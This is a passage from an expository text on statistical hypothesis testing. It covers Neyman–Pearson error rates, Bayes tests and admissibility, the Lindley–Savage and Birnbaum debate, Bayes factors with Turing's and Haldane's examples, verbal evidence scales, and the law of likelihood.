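| n | α + β with a cut-off of 1 | α + β with a size of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 + 0.159 = 0.317 | 0.050 + 0.361 = 0.411 |
| 10 | 0.057 + 0.057 = 0.114 | 0.050 + 0.065 = 0.115 |
| 30 | 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.006 | 0.050 + 0.000 = 0.050 |

At ten measurements the two policies nearly agree, because a size of 0.05 happens to put the cut-off close to 1. At thirty, the fixed size gives eight times the total error of the weighted policy. Extra data can reduce both kinds of error, but under a fixed size it reduces only β.

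### Prior probabilities and losses

The weights have a natural interpretation if one is willing to assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of H0 and H1. Let L₀ be the loss from rejecting H0 when it is true and L₁ the loss from failing to reject it when H1 is true, with no loss for a correct decision. Before the data arrive, the expected loss of a test is

π₀L₀α + π₁L₁β.

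Expected loss is a weighted sum of the two error rates, so the test that minimises it rejects H0 when the likelihood ratio exceeds π₀L₀/(π₁L₁). Dudley calls such a test a Bayes test.

Someone who ignores error rates and looks only at the observed data arrives at the same rule. Rejecting H0 has an expected loss of L₀ times the posterior probability of H0, and not rejecting it has an expected loss of L₁ times the posterior probability of H1. Rejection is therefore better when the posterior odds of H1 to H0 exceed L₀/L₁. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, this happens exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds π₀L₀/(π₁L₁). The rule chosen for its average performance thus agrees with the decision made after seeing the data, and the two justifications of the likelihood ratio are most similar in this case.

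In Royall's diagnostic example, a patient from the low-risk population who tests positive has posterior odds of disease of 47.5 to 999. The physician should treat this patient if leaving an ill person untreated is more than 21 times as bad as treating a healthy one.

An exercise in Dudley's notes shows how losses can put the cut-off far below 1. A blood measurement has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in healthy people, and mean 5 and standard deviation 1 in people with a certain disease, which affects 1 per cent of those tested. A missed case costs $600,000 and a false alarm $500. The cut-off is (0.99 × 500)/(0.01 × 600,000) = 0.0825, so the best rule raises the alarm on readings above about 2.67, even though some of these are twelve times as likely in a healthy person as in someone with the disease. The rule gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy people and misses 1 per cent of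 cases.

So rejecting H0 on data that favour it can be sensible. The low cut-off here comes from the costs and would stay at 0.0825 even if each patient gave thirty readings. But in the normal example at size 0.05, the cut-off fell to 0.0025 only because the sample grew.

### Neyman and Pearson on prior probabilities

Neyman and Pearson knew that prior probabilities would bear on the choice of cut-off. In a second paper later in 1933, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), they asked what an analysis of data could contribute to a statistician's final judgement regardless of the prior probabilities. Fisher had already found estimation rules whose reliability did not depend on prior probabilities, but Neyman and Pearson thought that tests needed a fresh discussion.

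A test's size and its power against any particular alternative both meet this requirement, because neither calculation involves a prior. The overall probability of error, π₀α + π₁β, does depend on the prior and lies between α and β. For the 5 per cent test with four measurements, it could be anything from 0.05 to 0.361. For the rule "reject when x̄ is above ½", it is 0.159 under every prior, because the two error rates are equal. No test of four measurements can guarantee a lower probability of error, because α + β is never below 0.317 and so the larger of the two rates is never below 0.159.

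This can be used to choose a cut-off without a prior, but it works badly when H1 includes means close to 0. Against a mean of almost 0, a test's power is barely greater than its size, so α + β is nearly 1 and the larger of the two is at least about ½. Neyman and Pearson suggested in a footnote that one might leave out alternatives that differ only slightly from H0, because accepting H0 when one of them was true would not be serious enough to count as an error. Another footnote mentions mass production, where a factory uses tests routinely and errors of judgement waste energy or money. Both remarks concern the harm that errors do, although the paper aimed to avoid the prior probabilities needed to calculate expected harm.

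### Admissible tests

A test is the wrong choice whatever the weights if another test has a lower rate of one error and no higher rate of the other. Such a test is called inadmissible. Abraham Wald, who extended Neyman and Pearson's theory into a general theory of statistical decisions, found that the admissible tests of two simple hypotheses are the Bayes tests, apart from some extreme cases.

Dudley proves this by showing that the admissible tests are the likelihood-ratio tests, and that a test is a Bayes test exactly when it is a likelihood-ratio test with cut-off π₀L₀/(π₁L₁). Any positive cut-off c has this form for some priors and losses, such as equal losses and a prior probability of c/(1 + c) for H0. The exceptions have a cut-off of zero or infinity. In the normal example, never rejecting H0 is admissible because its size is 0, but it is not a Bayes test for any prior that gives H1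 a positive probability.

With equal losses, the 5 per cent test is the Bayes test for someone who gives H0 a prior probability of 0.78 when there are four measurements, and 0.0025 when there are thirty. An investigator who uses these tests need not hold those priors, because the cut-off depends on the product of priors and losses, and unequal losses can give the same cut-off with different priors. Wald's result shows only that an admissible test behaves as if some weights had produced it. It does not require the weights to stay the same from one experiment to the next.

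### When a coin chooses the sample size

The next example shows what an investigator loses by letting the weights change. A fair coin decides whether the investigator takes four measurements or thirty, and the investigator knows which. Testing at 5 per cent in either case gives an overall size of 0.05 and power of (0.639 + 1.000)/2 = 0.82.

The coin and the measurements form a single experiment with simple hypotheses, so the lemma applies to it. The probability of heads is the same under H0 and H1, so it cancels from the ratio. The best overall test therefore uses the same cut-off for both sample sizes. For an overall Type I error rate of 0.05, that cut-off is about 1.8.

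| Policy | Size, n = 4 | Size, n = 30 | Power, n = 4 | Power, n = 30 | Overall size | Overall power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent in each case | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.639 | above 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| One cut-off of 1.8 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.760 | 0.996 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The gain comes from allocating the permitted false rejections where they add the most power. At the 5 per cent boundary with thirty measurements, a small increase in size raises power by 0.0025 times that increase. With four measurements, it raises power by 3.63 times the increase. Using the same likelihood-ratio cut-off for both sample sizes makes these two rates equal.

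A cut-off of 2.2 for both sample sizes gives an overall size of 0.042 and a power of 0.86, both better than with a 5 per cent test at each sample size. The two 5 per cent tests therefore form an inadmissible policy, even though each is admissible for its own sample size.

An investigator who has taken four measurements may not care about this, because a false-rejection rate averaged over both outcomes of the coin toss does not describe the experiment that was carried out. Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian, notes in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision* (Lindley, 1977) that conventional statisticians usually do treat the result of such a coin toss as given when they interpret data, as they do any quantity whose distribution does not depend on the hypotheses (an ancillary). On this view the relevant size is the one for four measurements, and 0.098 is too large for someone who wanted 0.05.

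Another odd result of holding the overall size at 0.05 is that the decision can depend on an experiment that was not run. If the coin had chosen between four measurements and ten, instead of four and thirty, the best cut-off would be about 2.6. Four measurements with a likelihood ratio of 2 would then not lead to rejection, although they do when the other option is thirty measurements.

If the size is fixed, one must either give up power overall or let the verdict depend on the sample size that was not used. Fixing the weights instead removes this conflict. The overall value of aα + bβ is the average of its values for the two sample sizes, so minimising it for each sample size also minimises the average, and the cut-off is a/b both before and after the toss.

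### The Lindley–Savage argument

Someone who favours fixed weights may still ask why the errors should simply be added. The American statistician Leonard Savage thought there was an answer that Neyman and Pearson's followers had to accept. In a 1959 London lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), he observed that under their theory, the user surveys the available error rates and picks the combination he likes best. That choice is subjective, and Savage held that subjective probability would make it easier and more systematic.

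Savage and Lindley had worked out the supporting argument in 1955, partly in response to a suggestion, which Lindley thought was Erich Lehmann's, that investigators might draw indifference curves between α and β. Each curve would join pairs of error rates that an investigator thinks equally good. Lindley and Savage argued that the curves must be parallel straight lines. Birnbaum set out the argument formally in order to criticise it, and it needs three premises.

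1. When comparing tests of two simple hypotheses, only α and β matter. One can therefore represent each test by a point (α, β).
2. Some two different points are equally good. Birnbaum defended this by continuity. Error rates of (0, 0) are better than (0, 0.1), which is better than (0.1, 0.1). As one moves gradually from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), there should be a point that is neither better nor worse than (0, 0.1).
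3. If P and P′ are equally good, they remain so when one mixes each with the same third test. If a coin will decide between P and some test R, it makes no difference to replace P by P′.

Suppose an investigator is indifferent between two tests with error rates (α, β) of (0.05, 0.20) and (0.01, 0.40). Choosing between the tests with a fair coin gives error rates of (0.03, 0.30), the midpoint. By the third premise, with P itself as the third test, the midpoint is as good as either end. Biased coins give the other points between the two, so the indifference curve is straight. Along this line, β rises five times as much as α falls.

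We can also mix each of the two tests with a third, the test that never rejects H0, whose error rates are (0, 1). Using a fair coin to choose between the tests gives error rates of (0.025, 0.60) and (0.005, 0.70), and these two mixtures must be as good as each other. Along the line between them, β again rises by 5 for each unit that α falls. The slope is the same because the third point and the two original points form a triangle, and moving the same fraction of the way along two sides from their shared corner always gives a line parallel to the remaining side. By varying the third test and the probability of the coin, we can cover the whole square of possible error rates with parallel lines.

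All the lines have the form 5α + β = constant, and lower constants are better, so the investigator prefers the test that minimises 5α + β. That test has a cut-off of 5 whatever the sample size. In the normal example, it has a size of 0.036 and a power of 0.58 with four measurements, and a size of 0.001 and a power of 0.993 with thirty. One judgement about two pairs of error rates therefore fixes the cut-off for every experiment on these hypotheses with the same consequences.

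Savage concluded that anyone who accepts the premises is "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not". This overstates the result in one respect, because the argument yields only the ratio π₀L₀/(π₁L₁), which determines the investigator's choices but not the investigator's prior probabilities. A ratio of 5 could come from equal losses and a prior probability of 5/6 for H0, or from even prior odds and a loss five times as great for a false rejection as for a false acceptance.

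Investigators who insist on a size of at most 0.05 and then look for the greatest power reject the second premise. If they use the size only to break ties, no two different points are equally good for them. They prefer error rates of (0.0500, 0.90) to (0.0501, 0.01), which is hard to defend if both errors matter. Another problem is that their cut-off depends on whether they choose it before or after the coin toss that sets the sample size. Before the toss, they would use 1.8 for both outcomes. After it, they would use 3.63 or 0.0025, depending on the sample size.

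### Birnbaum's objection and the replies

Birnbaum accepted the second premise but objected to mixing tests. His objection depends on distinguishing two meanings of "reject H0". For a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample, rejecting H0 can mean taking an action, such as withholding the batch from sale. For a geneticist, rejecting the hypothesis that two genes lie on different chromosomes usually means reporting evidence against it. Birnbaum considered such a report incomplete without the test's error rates, so he wrote it as (reject H0 for H1, α, β).

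Birnbaum then described a geneticist's preferences among three tests, with error rates of (0.05, 0.05), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Strong but inconclusive evidence has already located all but one of the genes that control some immune reaction, and the study is to locate the last one. Birnbaum would prefer the (0.05, 0.05) test because he regarded either of its results as strong evidence, whereas the (0.1, 0) test might yield only a weak rejection. By symmetry, he would be indifferent between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). But (0.05, 0.05) is the midpoint of those two, so by the mixing premise it should be no better than they are.

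In another study he would have the opposite preference. If earlier work had located the other genes conclusively, he would rather take a chance on completing the map with conclusive evidence. A rejection by the (0, 0.1) test is conclusive, since that test never rejects a true H0, and so is a failure to reject by the (0.1, 0) test. The (0.05, 0.05) test can never give conclusive evidence. Both preferences seem reasonable, and both contradict the premise.

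Birnbaum traced the conflict to the fact that overall error rates ignore which test was run. When a coin chooses between the (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) tests, the overall error rates are (0.05, 0.05). But the geneticist knows which test the coin picked, and so knows whether a rejection is weak or conclusive. Averaging the rates treats both kinds of rejection as the same, which is right for the manufacturer, who withholds the batch in either case, but wrong for the geneticist. Birnbaum therefore found the mixing premise plausible for actions but denied that it had any force against the usual reporting of scientific tests.

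His paper appeared with replies. Lindley answered with an experiment that has three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Rejecting on 1 or 2 has error rates of (0.1, 0), and rejecting only on 2 has rates of (0, 0.1). Getting rates of (0.05, 0.05) requires tossing a fair coin when the outcome is 1 and rejecting if it lands heads. Birnbaum's first pattern of preferences favours this last test, so he would value the evidence more when an irrelevant coin toss was involved. Outcome 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is uninformative whether or not a coin is tossed.

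Birnbaum could reply that he meant a test whose results were all strong evidence, not one that relies on a coin, but his notation gives both tests the same α and β. If the tests differ as evidence, the error rates do not fully describe the evidence, which is what he introduced the notation to do. Lindley also showed that the supposed guarantee can fail without a coin. Let a measurement be uniform between 0 and 1 under H0 and between 0.9 and 1.9 under H1, and reject H0 when it is above 0.95. Both error rates are 0.05. Under either hypothesis, the measurement falls between 0.9 and 1 one time in ten. The likelihood ratio there is 1, so the result would be counted as strong evidence even though the measurement favours neither hypothesis.

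The Harvard statistician John Pratt argued in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'* (Pratt, 1977) that Lindley and Savage had worked entirely within Neyman and Pearson's own formulation. If that formulation misrepresents scientific testing, the Lindley–Savage argument loses its relevance, but so does the case for ordinary tests that rests on the same formulation, which the objection was meant to protect. The Bayesian position has other supports. Pratt's argument is persuasive as far as the lemma is concerned. The lemma picks out the best test by its α and β, so anyone who says that tests with the same rates may differ in value needs a further reason for wanting the lowest rates.

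Cedric Smith, a British statistician and geneticist, defended neither side. In *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (Smith, 1977), he traced the disagreement to the first premise. As he understood it, Savage was addressing people who thought that how strongly a test convinces depends only on α and β, and showed them that it must then depend on a weighted sum of the two. Birnbaum abandoned that assumption in his examples by also taking into account which test the coin selected. Smith thought the assumption hardly tenable, since one significant result may be borderline and another overwhelming. He called the argument a "missionary effort" aimed at the followers of Neyman and Pearson, rather than a proof of Savage's theory from first principles.

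Lindley agreed with Smith that the argument was irrelevant to the dispute, because it begins by granting that error rates are the right things to compare. He preferred to start from conditions on reasonable decisions. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that a person who would prefer an option whether H0 or H1 were true should also prefer it without knowing which is true. Axioms of this kind imply both Bayes' theorem and the rule of maximising expected utility, and the cut-off π₀L₀/(π₁L₁) follows without any premise about mixing error rates. Someone who will not state a prior or a loss can reject these axioms too, but must then say which one fails.

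## The Bayes factor and its place in posterior odds

The rule that multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let D stand for the data. The probability that H1 is true and D occurs is P(H1)·P(D | H1), and it is also P(D)·P(H1 | D). Setting the two equal gives

P(H1 | D) = P(H1)·P(D | H1) / P(D).

The same equation holds for H0. Dividing one by the other gives

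P(H1 | D)/P(H0 | D) = [P(H1)/P(H0)] × [P(D | H1)/P(D | H0)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the first bracket is the prior odds, and the second bracket is the Bayes factor, B. Dividing cancels P(D), which is often hard to calculate because it depends on every hypothesis that could account for the data. The odds between H1 and H0 therefore do not depend on which other hypotheses are considered. If both hypotheses are simple, B is the likelihood ratio.

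Wrinch and Jeffreys published this form of the theorem in 1921, and Etz and Wagenmakers regard it as the foundation of Bayesian testing. Alan Turing arrived at it independently while breaking German ciphers. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, Turing (2015) named it the "factor principle" and illustrated it with invented figures. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, and two-thirds of these men die in bed, as do a quarter of the men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed multiplies the odds of heart failure by (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, from 1/4 to 2/3. I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that when he told Turing the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing replied, "I suppose so".

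### The marginal likelihood

For a composite hypothesis, one first averages the probability of the data over the possible parameter values. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked through an early example in a 1932 paper that was neglected until Etz and Wagenmakers drew attention to it. Haldane considered two genes in a species of primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. If the genes lie on different chromosomes (H0), half of the offspring will show new combinations of the two traits, which he counted as "cross-overs". If they lie on the same chromosome (H1), the proportion θ of cross-overs is below one half, and Haldane took every value from 0 to ½ to be equally likely. In his example, 160 of 400 seedlings are cross-overs.

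Under H0 the probability of this count is 1.29 × 10⁻⁵. Under H1 it depends on θ. Divide the range of θ into small pieces, multiply the prior probability of each piece by the probability of the data for a θ in that piece, and add the products. In the limit the sum becomes an integral,

P(D | H1) = ∫ P(D | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where π is the prior density of θ under H1. This average is the marginal likelihood. Here it is very close to 2/401, or 0.0050, so B is about 386 in favour of the same chromosome. Two genes picked at random share a chromosome one time in twelve, so the prior odds are 1 to 11. The posterior odds are then 35 to 1, and the probability that the genes share a chromosome is 0.972.

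When H0 is simple, B is also the average of the likelihood ratios of each value of θ against H0, weighted by the prior. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, reports that Turing had noticed a special case of this result. In Haldane's example, the ratio is about 3,150 for θ = 0.4, the value that fits best, but below 1 for every θ up to 0.3. B is 386, which averages over both the values of θ that fit the data well and those that fit them badly.

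Once a hypothesis has a prior on its parameters, it assigns a single probability to each possible outcome, as a simple hypothesis does. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then applies to it, but the power is an average over the prior.

H0 can have unknown parameters too. In the first test of his 1935 paper, Jeffreys asked whether two populations contain the same proportion of members with some property. Under H0 there is one unknown proportion, and under H1 there are two unrelated ones, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Suppose that 8 of 10 members of the first sample have the property and 3 of 10 of the second. Apart from a constant that cancels, the marginal likelihoods are

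- under H0, 11!·9!/21!
- under H1, (8!·2!/11!) × (3!·7!/11!)

and B is 5.4. If both samples had 5 out of 10, B would be 0.50, which doubles the odds that the proportions are equal.

An ordinary test does not measure support for H0. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe a study of *E. coli* in which the investigators' theory implied that a mutation would be equally common in two cell lines. The observed rates were about equal and a standard test did not reject equality, but the investigators could not say how strongly the data favoured their theory.

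### An unknown normal mean

H0 is the same as in the normal example, where the n measurements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under H1, the mean μ is now unknown and has a normal prior centred on 0 with variance τ². As before, the data matter only through x̄, so we can work with its density.

The sample mean is μ plus an error with variance 1/n. Under H0, x̄ is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Under H1, μ itself varies with variance τ², and because variances of independent quantities add, x̄ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ² + 1/n. The ratio of the two densities at the observed x̄ is

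B = √[(1/n)/(τ² + 1/n)] · exp[(x̄²/2)(n − 1/(τ² + 1/n))].

Since 1/(τ² + 1/n) = n/(1 + nτ²), writing z = √n x̄ gives

B = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) · exp[(z²/2) · nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

The exponential grows as the sample mean moves away from 0. The factor in front is always below 1 and falls as the prior widens, because a wide prior puts much of its probability on means that the data rule out.

With sixteen measurements, a sample mean of 0.75 and τ = 1, z is 3 and B = 0.243 × 69.1 = 16.8. The same data gave a likelihood ratio of 54.6 for a mean of exactly 1 against 0. If the sample mean had been 0, B would have been 0.243, or about 4 to 1 in favour of H0.

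The formula also replaces the arbitrary multiple of the standard error that Jeffreys objected to. The new multiple is calculated, and it rises with the amount of data. With τ = 1, B passes 1 when the sample mean is 1.7 standard errors from 0 for sixteen measurements, 2.2 for a hundred and 3.0 for ten thousand. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, takes fifty measurements with z = 2, which is significant in a two-sided test at 5 per cent. With τ = 0.8, the factor in favour of H1 is only 1.2, and a larger τ can make it favour H0.

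### Weight of evidence

Suppose we also learn that the man in Turing's example slept on the ground floor and that his father died of heart failure. Among men who die of heart failure, half slept on the ground floor and two-fifths had a father who died of it. Among other men, the proportions are one-twentieth and one-sixth. Turing assumed that the three facts are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not. Their probabilities then multiply under each hypothesis, and so do the factors.

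Cryptographers had to multiply thousands of such factors, so Turing worked with logarithms, which turn products into sums. He measured the results in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. The name comes from Banbury, where printers made his colleagues' scoring sheets.

| | Odds or factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/4 | −6.0 |
| Died in bed | 8/3 | 4.3 |
| Father died of heart failure | 12/5 | 3.8 |
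| Slept on the ground floor | 10 | 10.0 |
| Posterior odds | 16 | 12.0 |

Good called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence, as Peirce had. Good thought that a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. In one of his examples, a die is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six gives 3 decibans of evidence for loading, and any other face gives 1 deciban against it.

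Good also derived the logarithm from requirements on any measure of evidence. Such a measure should depend only on the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false, and together with the prior probability it should determine the posterior probability. In the odds form, the data affect the posterior only through the ratio of those probabilities, so the measure must be an increasing function of that ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, the function has to be a logarithm, with only its base left to choose.

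Turing applied the method to the Vigenère cipher, which uses a repeating key to set how far each letter of a message is shifted along the alphabet. When the ciphertext is written in rows as long as the key, every letter in a column has the same shift. To test whether the first letter of the key was B, Turing undid that shift for the nine letters of the first column and scored each resulting letter by its frequency in English. A Q counted heavily against B, though three S's counted in its favour. The total was −17 half-decibans, a factor of about 1/7, which lowered the odds on B from 1 to 25 to about 1 to 177.

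He remarked that treating the letters as independent evidence was "not quite correct". If the key letter is B, the ciphertext letters are independent to a good approximation. If it is not B, it is one of the 25 other letters, the same one for the whole column. The first ciphertext letter then gives some information about which key letter was used, and so about the later letters in the column. "Not B" is a composite hypothesis, and for composite hypotheses weights of evidence do not simply add.

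### A second batch of data

For data that arrive in two batches, D₁ and D₂, the rule that always holds is

B(D₁ and D₂) = B(D₁) × P(D₂ | D₁, H1)/P(D₂ | D₁, H0).

The second ratio uses the probabilities of the new data given the old. If both hypotheses are simple and the batches are independent, the second ratio does not depend on D₁, and the factors multiply. The statistician Herman Rubin pointed out to Good that the simple additive rule usually requires these conditions. If H1 has an unknown parameter, the first batch changes the probabilities of its values, so the second ratio has to be calculated with the updated prior.

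If we split the sixteen measurements with mean 0.75 into two batches of eight, each with mean 0.75, and keep τ = 1, the formula gives B = (1/3)·exp(2) = 2.46 for each batch. The product of these two factors is 6.1, but the factor for all sixteen measurements is 16.8.

Updating the prior after the first batch removes the discrepancy. Under H1, μ then has a normal distribution with mean 0.667 and variance 1/9, so the predicted mean of the second batch is normal with mean 0.667 and variance 1/9 + 1/8. Under H0, it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/8. At 0.75, the ratio of the H1 density to the H0 density is 6.80, and 2.46 × 6.80 = 16.8.

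Reusing the original prior can also err in the other direction. If the second batch had a mean of −0.75, its factor under the original prior would again be 2.46, since the formula depends only on z². The product would still be 6.1 in favour of H1, although the sixteen measurements together have a mean of 0 and favour H0 by 4 to 1. Multiplying the factors this way would be correct if each batch had its own mean and knowing one mean gave no information about the other.

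### Predictions made before the data

Kass and Raftery observe that the marginal likelihood is the probability one would have calculated for the observed data before seeing any of them. The Bayes factor therefore compares two sets of predictions. In Haldane's example, every count of cross-overs from 0 to 170 has a probability of about 0.005 under H1, while under H0 the probability is concentrated near 200. The count of 160 is far more probable under H1 than under H0. A count of 200 would have had probability 0.040 under H0 and 0.0025 under H1, a factor of 16 in favour of H0. Some value of θ under H1 predicts a count of 200 practically as well as H0 does, but H1 spreads its probability over many other counts.

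The Bayes factor can also be computed one measurement at a time. Suppose one forecaster uses H1 and another uses H0. Before each measurement, each forecaster updates their prior on the earlier measurements and states a distribution for the next one. Their score is the logarithm of the probability, or density, that this distribution gave to the value that occurred. By the rule for successive batches, each forecaster's scores add up to the logarithm of the marginal likelihood under their hypothesis. The weight of evidence is the H1 forecaster's total score minus the H0 forecaster's. B is therefore meaningful even if both hypotheses are false, since one can compare two forecasters without supposing that either has the right model.

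The early forecasts depend heavily on the prior and count as much as the later ones. Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026) list this among the objections to the method in *Stochastic Bayes factors*. A model with a vague prior may forecast badly at first and lose the comparison, even though it would predict new data well once fitted to the old.

### What the factor leaves to others

The Bayes factor does not depend on the prior odds, so investigators can report it to readers who disagree about them. Turing imagined three messages in an unfamiliar cipher, each with V as its seventeenth letter and G as its eighteenth. He put the prior probability of a rule requiring this at one in five million, a figure based partly on what he called "a complete guess". If the letters were random, the pair would appear in all three messages with probability 1/676³, so the factor was about 309 million regardless of the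 prior, and the posterior odds were about 62 to 1. A colleague who thought the rule a hundred times less probable could use the same factor and get odds of 0.6 to 1.

Separating the Bayes factor from the prior odds is also useful when the prior odds are hard to define. Good asked what the initial probability of an accused person's guilt should be. It is much smaller for a random person in the world than for someone known to live in the village where the crime took place.

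This separation is complete only when the hypotheses are simple. For composite hypotheses, B still depends on the prior on the parameters, and readers who reject that prior cannot correct for it by changing the prior odds.

B measures a change in belief, so it cannot give the probability of a hypothesis without prior odds. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld put a puzzle about this to Good. Two coins each have an even chance of landing heads, but they are linked so that both do so only 5 per cent of the time. Once we learn that the first coin landed heads, "both landed heads" and "the second landed heads" are equivalent, and each has probability 0.1. Yet the first coin's result was evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability had been 0.05, and against the second, whose probability had been 0.5. Seidenfeld thought this made the weight of evidence a poor guide to what to believe. Good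 replied that the two hypotheses were not equivalent beforehand and started from different odds. He was right, and it follows that a large Bayes factor alone is no reason to believe a hypothesis.

Decisions also depend on the consequences of each action. When Seidenfeld asked what to do with the weight of evidence, Good's answer was to add it to the prior log-odds and then combine the result with utilities. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) cautions that the weight of evidence is a statistic, so a repeat of the experiment may well produce a different value.

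A large factor also doesn't show that the favoured hypothesis is true. Turing described his own argument about V and G as partly fallacious because it allowed for only two possibilities. The cipher might, for instance, have replaced each letter with a fixed substitute, with VG standing for a common pair such as TH. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, give another example. Programs such as zip can shorten the output of some random number generators. Let H0 be that the bits are fair coin tosses, and let the rival give each string a probability of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits after compression. If zip shortens 1,000 bits to 900, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ in favour of the rival. This is overwhelming evidence against fair tosses, but nobody supposes that the rival, a by-product of the compression program, describes how the bits arose.

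### Verbal scales

Jeffreys gave verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor B, with boundaries at half-powers of ten (5, 10, 15 and 20 decibans). Kass and Raftery instead used twice the natural logarithm of B, with boundaries at 2, 6 and 10, because familiar likelihood-ratio statistics are on the same scale.

| Jeffreys: B | Evidence against H0 | Kass and Raftery: B | Evidence against H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
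| 1 to 3.2 | bare mention | 1 to 3 | bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | substantial | 3 to 20 | positive |
| 10 to 32 | strong | 20 to 150 | strong |
| 32 to 100 | very strong | above 150 | very strong |
| above 100 | decisive | | |

The factor of 16.8 from the sixteen measurements is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale and "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. No theorem determines which word is right. Kass and Raftery presented Jeffreys's categories as a rough description of scientific standards of evidence, and recommended their own categories because these had seemed appropriate in their experience. Egidi and Ntzoufras call Jeffreys's scale empirical and subjective. According to Statlect's *Jeffreys scale*, Lee and Wagenmakers later replaced "substantial" with "moderate" because the original sounded too decisive.

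The labels fit belief best when the prior odds are even. A factor of 20 then gives H1 a probability of 0.95, and a factor of 100 gives it 0.99. With other prior odds, the labels can mislead badly. Royall's positive test result has a factor of 47.5, which is "very strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale, but a patient from the low-risk population who tested positive had a 4.5 per cent chance of disease. The evidence required also depends on the stakes. Kass and Raftery cite the forensic statistician Ian Evett, who argued that a conviction should rest on forensic evidence alone only if the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000.

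Some investigators use the thresholds as rules for inferring that an effect is real. *My BJPS paper* (2025), a post on the Error Statistics blog, objects that such rules take no account of how often they lead to error. These error rates can be calculated, but they vary with sample size. In the normal example with τ = 1, when H0 is true, the Bayes factor exceeds 10 in about one in 200 experiments with sixteen measurements, and in about one in 440 with a hundred.

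## Whether an observed likelihood ratio measures evidence

Calling a factor of 16.8 "strong evidence" goes beyond both arguments for the likelihood ratio, because neither Bayes' theorem nor the Neyman–Pearson lemma contains a concept of evidence. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about what the ratio from a single experiment shows.

### Rules of behaviour

Neyman and Pearson began their 1933 paper with a question from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. When a group of stars looks close together from the earth, can one prove that it forms a system by showing that chance would seldom produce it? Bertrand doubted that any test of this kind was reliable, and Neyman and Pearson agreed that none was reliable for judging one particular group. Any exact angular distance has probability zero, so improbability alone cannot show which distances are suspicious.

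Neyman and Pearson asked only for a rule of behaviour with low error rates. Such a rule, they wrote, "tells us nothing" about whether a particular hypothesis is true. Neyman held this view for decades. Goodman (1993), in *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood*, quotes him as calling the decision to apply a statistical formula an act of will, better described as "inductive behavior" than as inductive reasoning.

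Goodman concludes that a Neyman–Pearson test contains no measure of evidence, because its result shows only whether the outcome fell in the rejection region, not where. In the normal example with four measurements and a size of 0.05, sample means of 0.83 and 2 both lead to rejecting H0, although their likelihood ratios are 3.7 and 403. Fisher thought such testing was a poor model of science. He held that scientists have a duty to draw conclusions from their data and explain them to colleagues, and that decision rules could not relieve them of that duty.

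Pearson was less committed to rules of behaviour than Neyman was. In 1974 notes that Birnbaum quotes, Pearson recalled that his outlook as a practising statistician had been evidential, and he complained that people had concentrated on the behavioural reading "to an absurd extent". Even the 1933 paper has a passage about accepting or rejecting hypotheses with varying degrees of confidence, which a rule of behaviour alone cannot express.

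The behavioural reading is consistent and suits a factory that inspects thousands of batches, but it offers little to a scientist who has done one experiment and wants to know what the result shows.

### The law of likelihood

The law of likelihood gives the scientist a direct answer. It states that data support H1 over H0 if and only if they are more probable under H1 than under H0, and that the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that support. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965) and proposed it as a conjecture to be tested by its consequences. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards built a method of inference on likelihood in a 1972 book, and Royall became the law's best-known defender.

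Royall gave two grounds for the law of likelihood. The first starts from an undisputed case. If H1 implies that an event must happen and H0 implies that it cannot, then the event supports H1 over H0. The law extends this judgement to events that are merely more probable under one hypothesis than the other, so the better-supported hypothesis is the one that gave the observed event the higher probability.

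The second ground for the law of likelihood is that it agrees with Bayes' theorem whenever the hypotheses have probabilities. In the diagnostic example, a positive result raises the odds of disease even for the patient who is probably healthy, so Royall called it "simply and unequivocally wrong" to read the result as evidence of health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives a general form of the law from the theorem.

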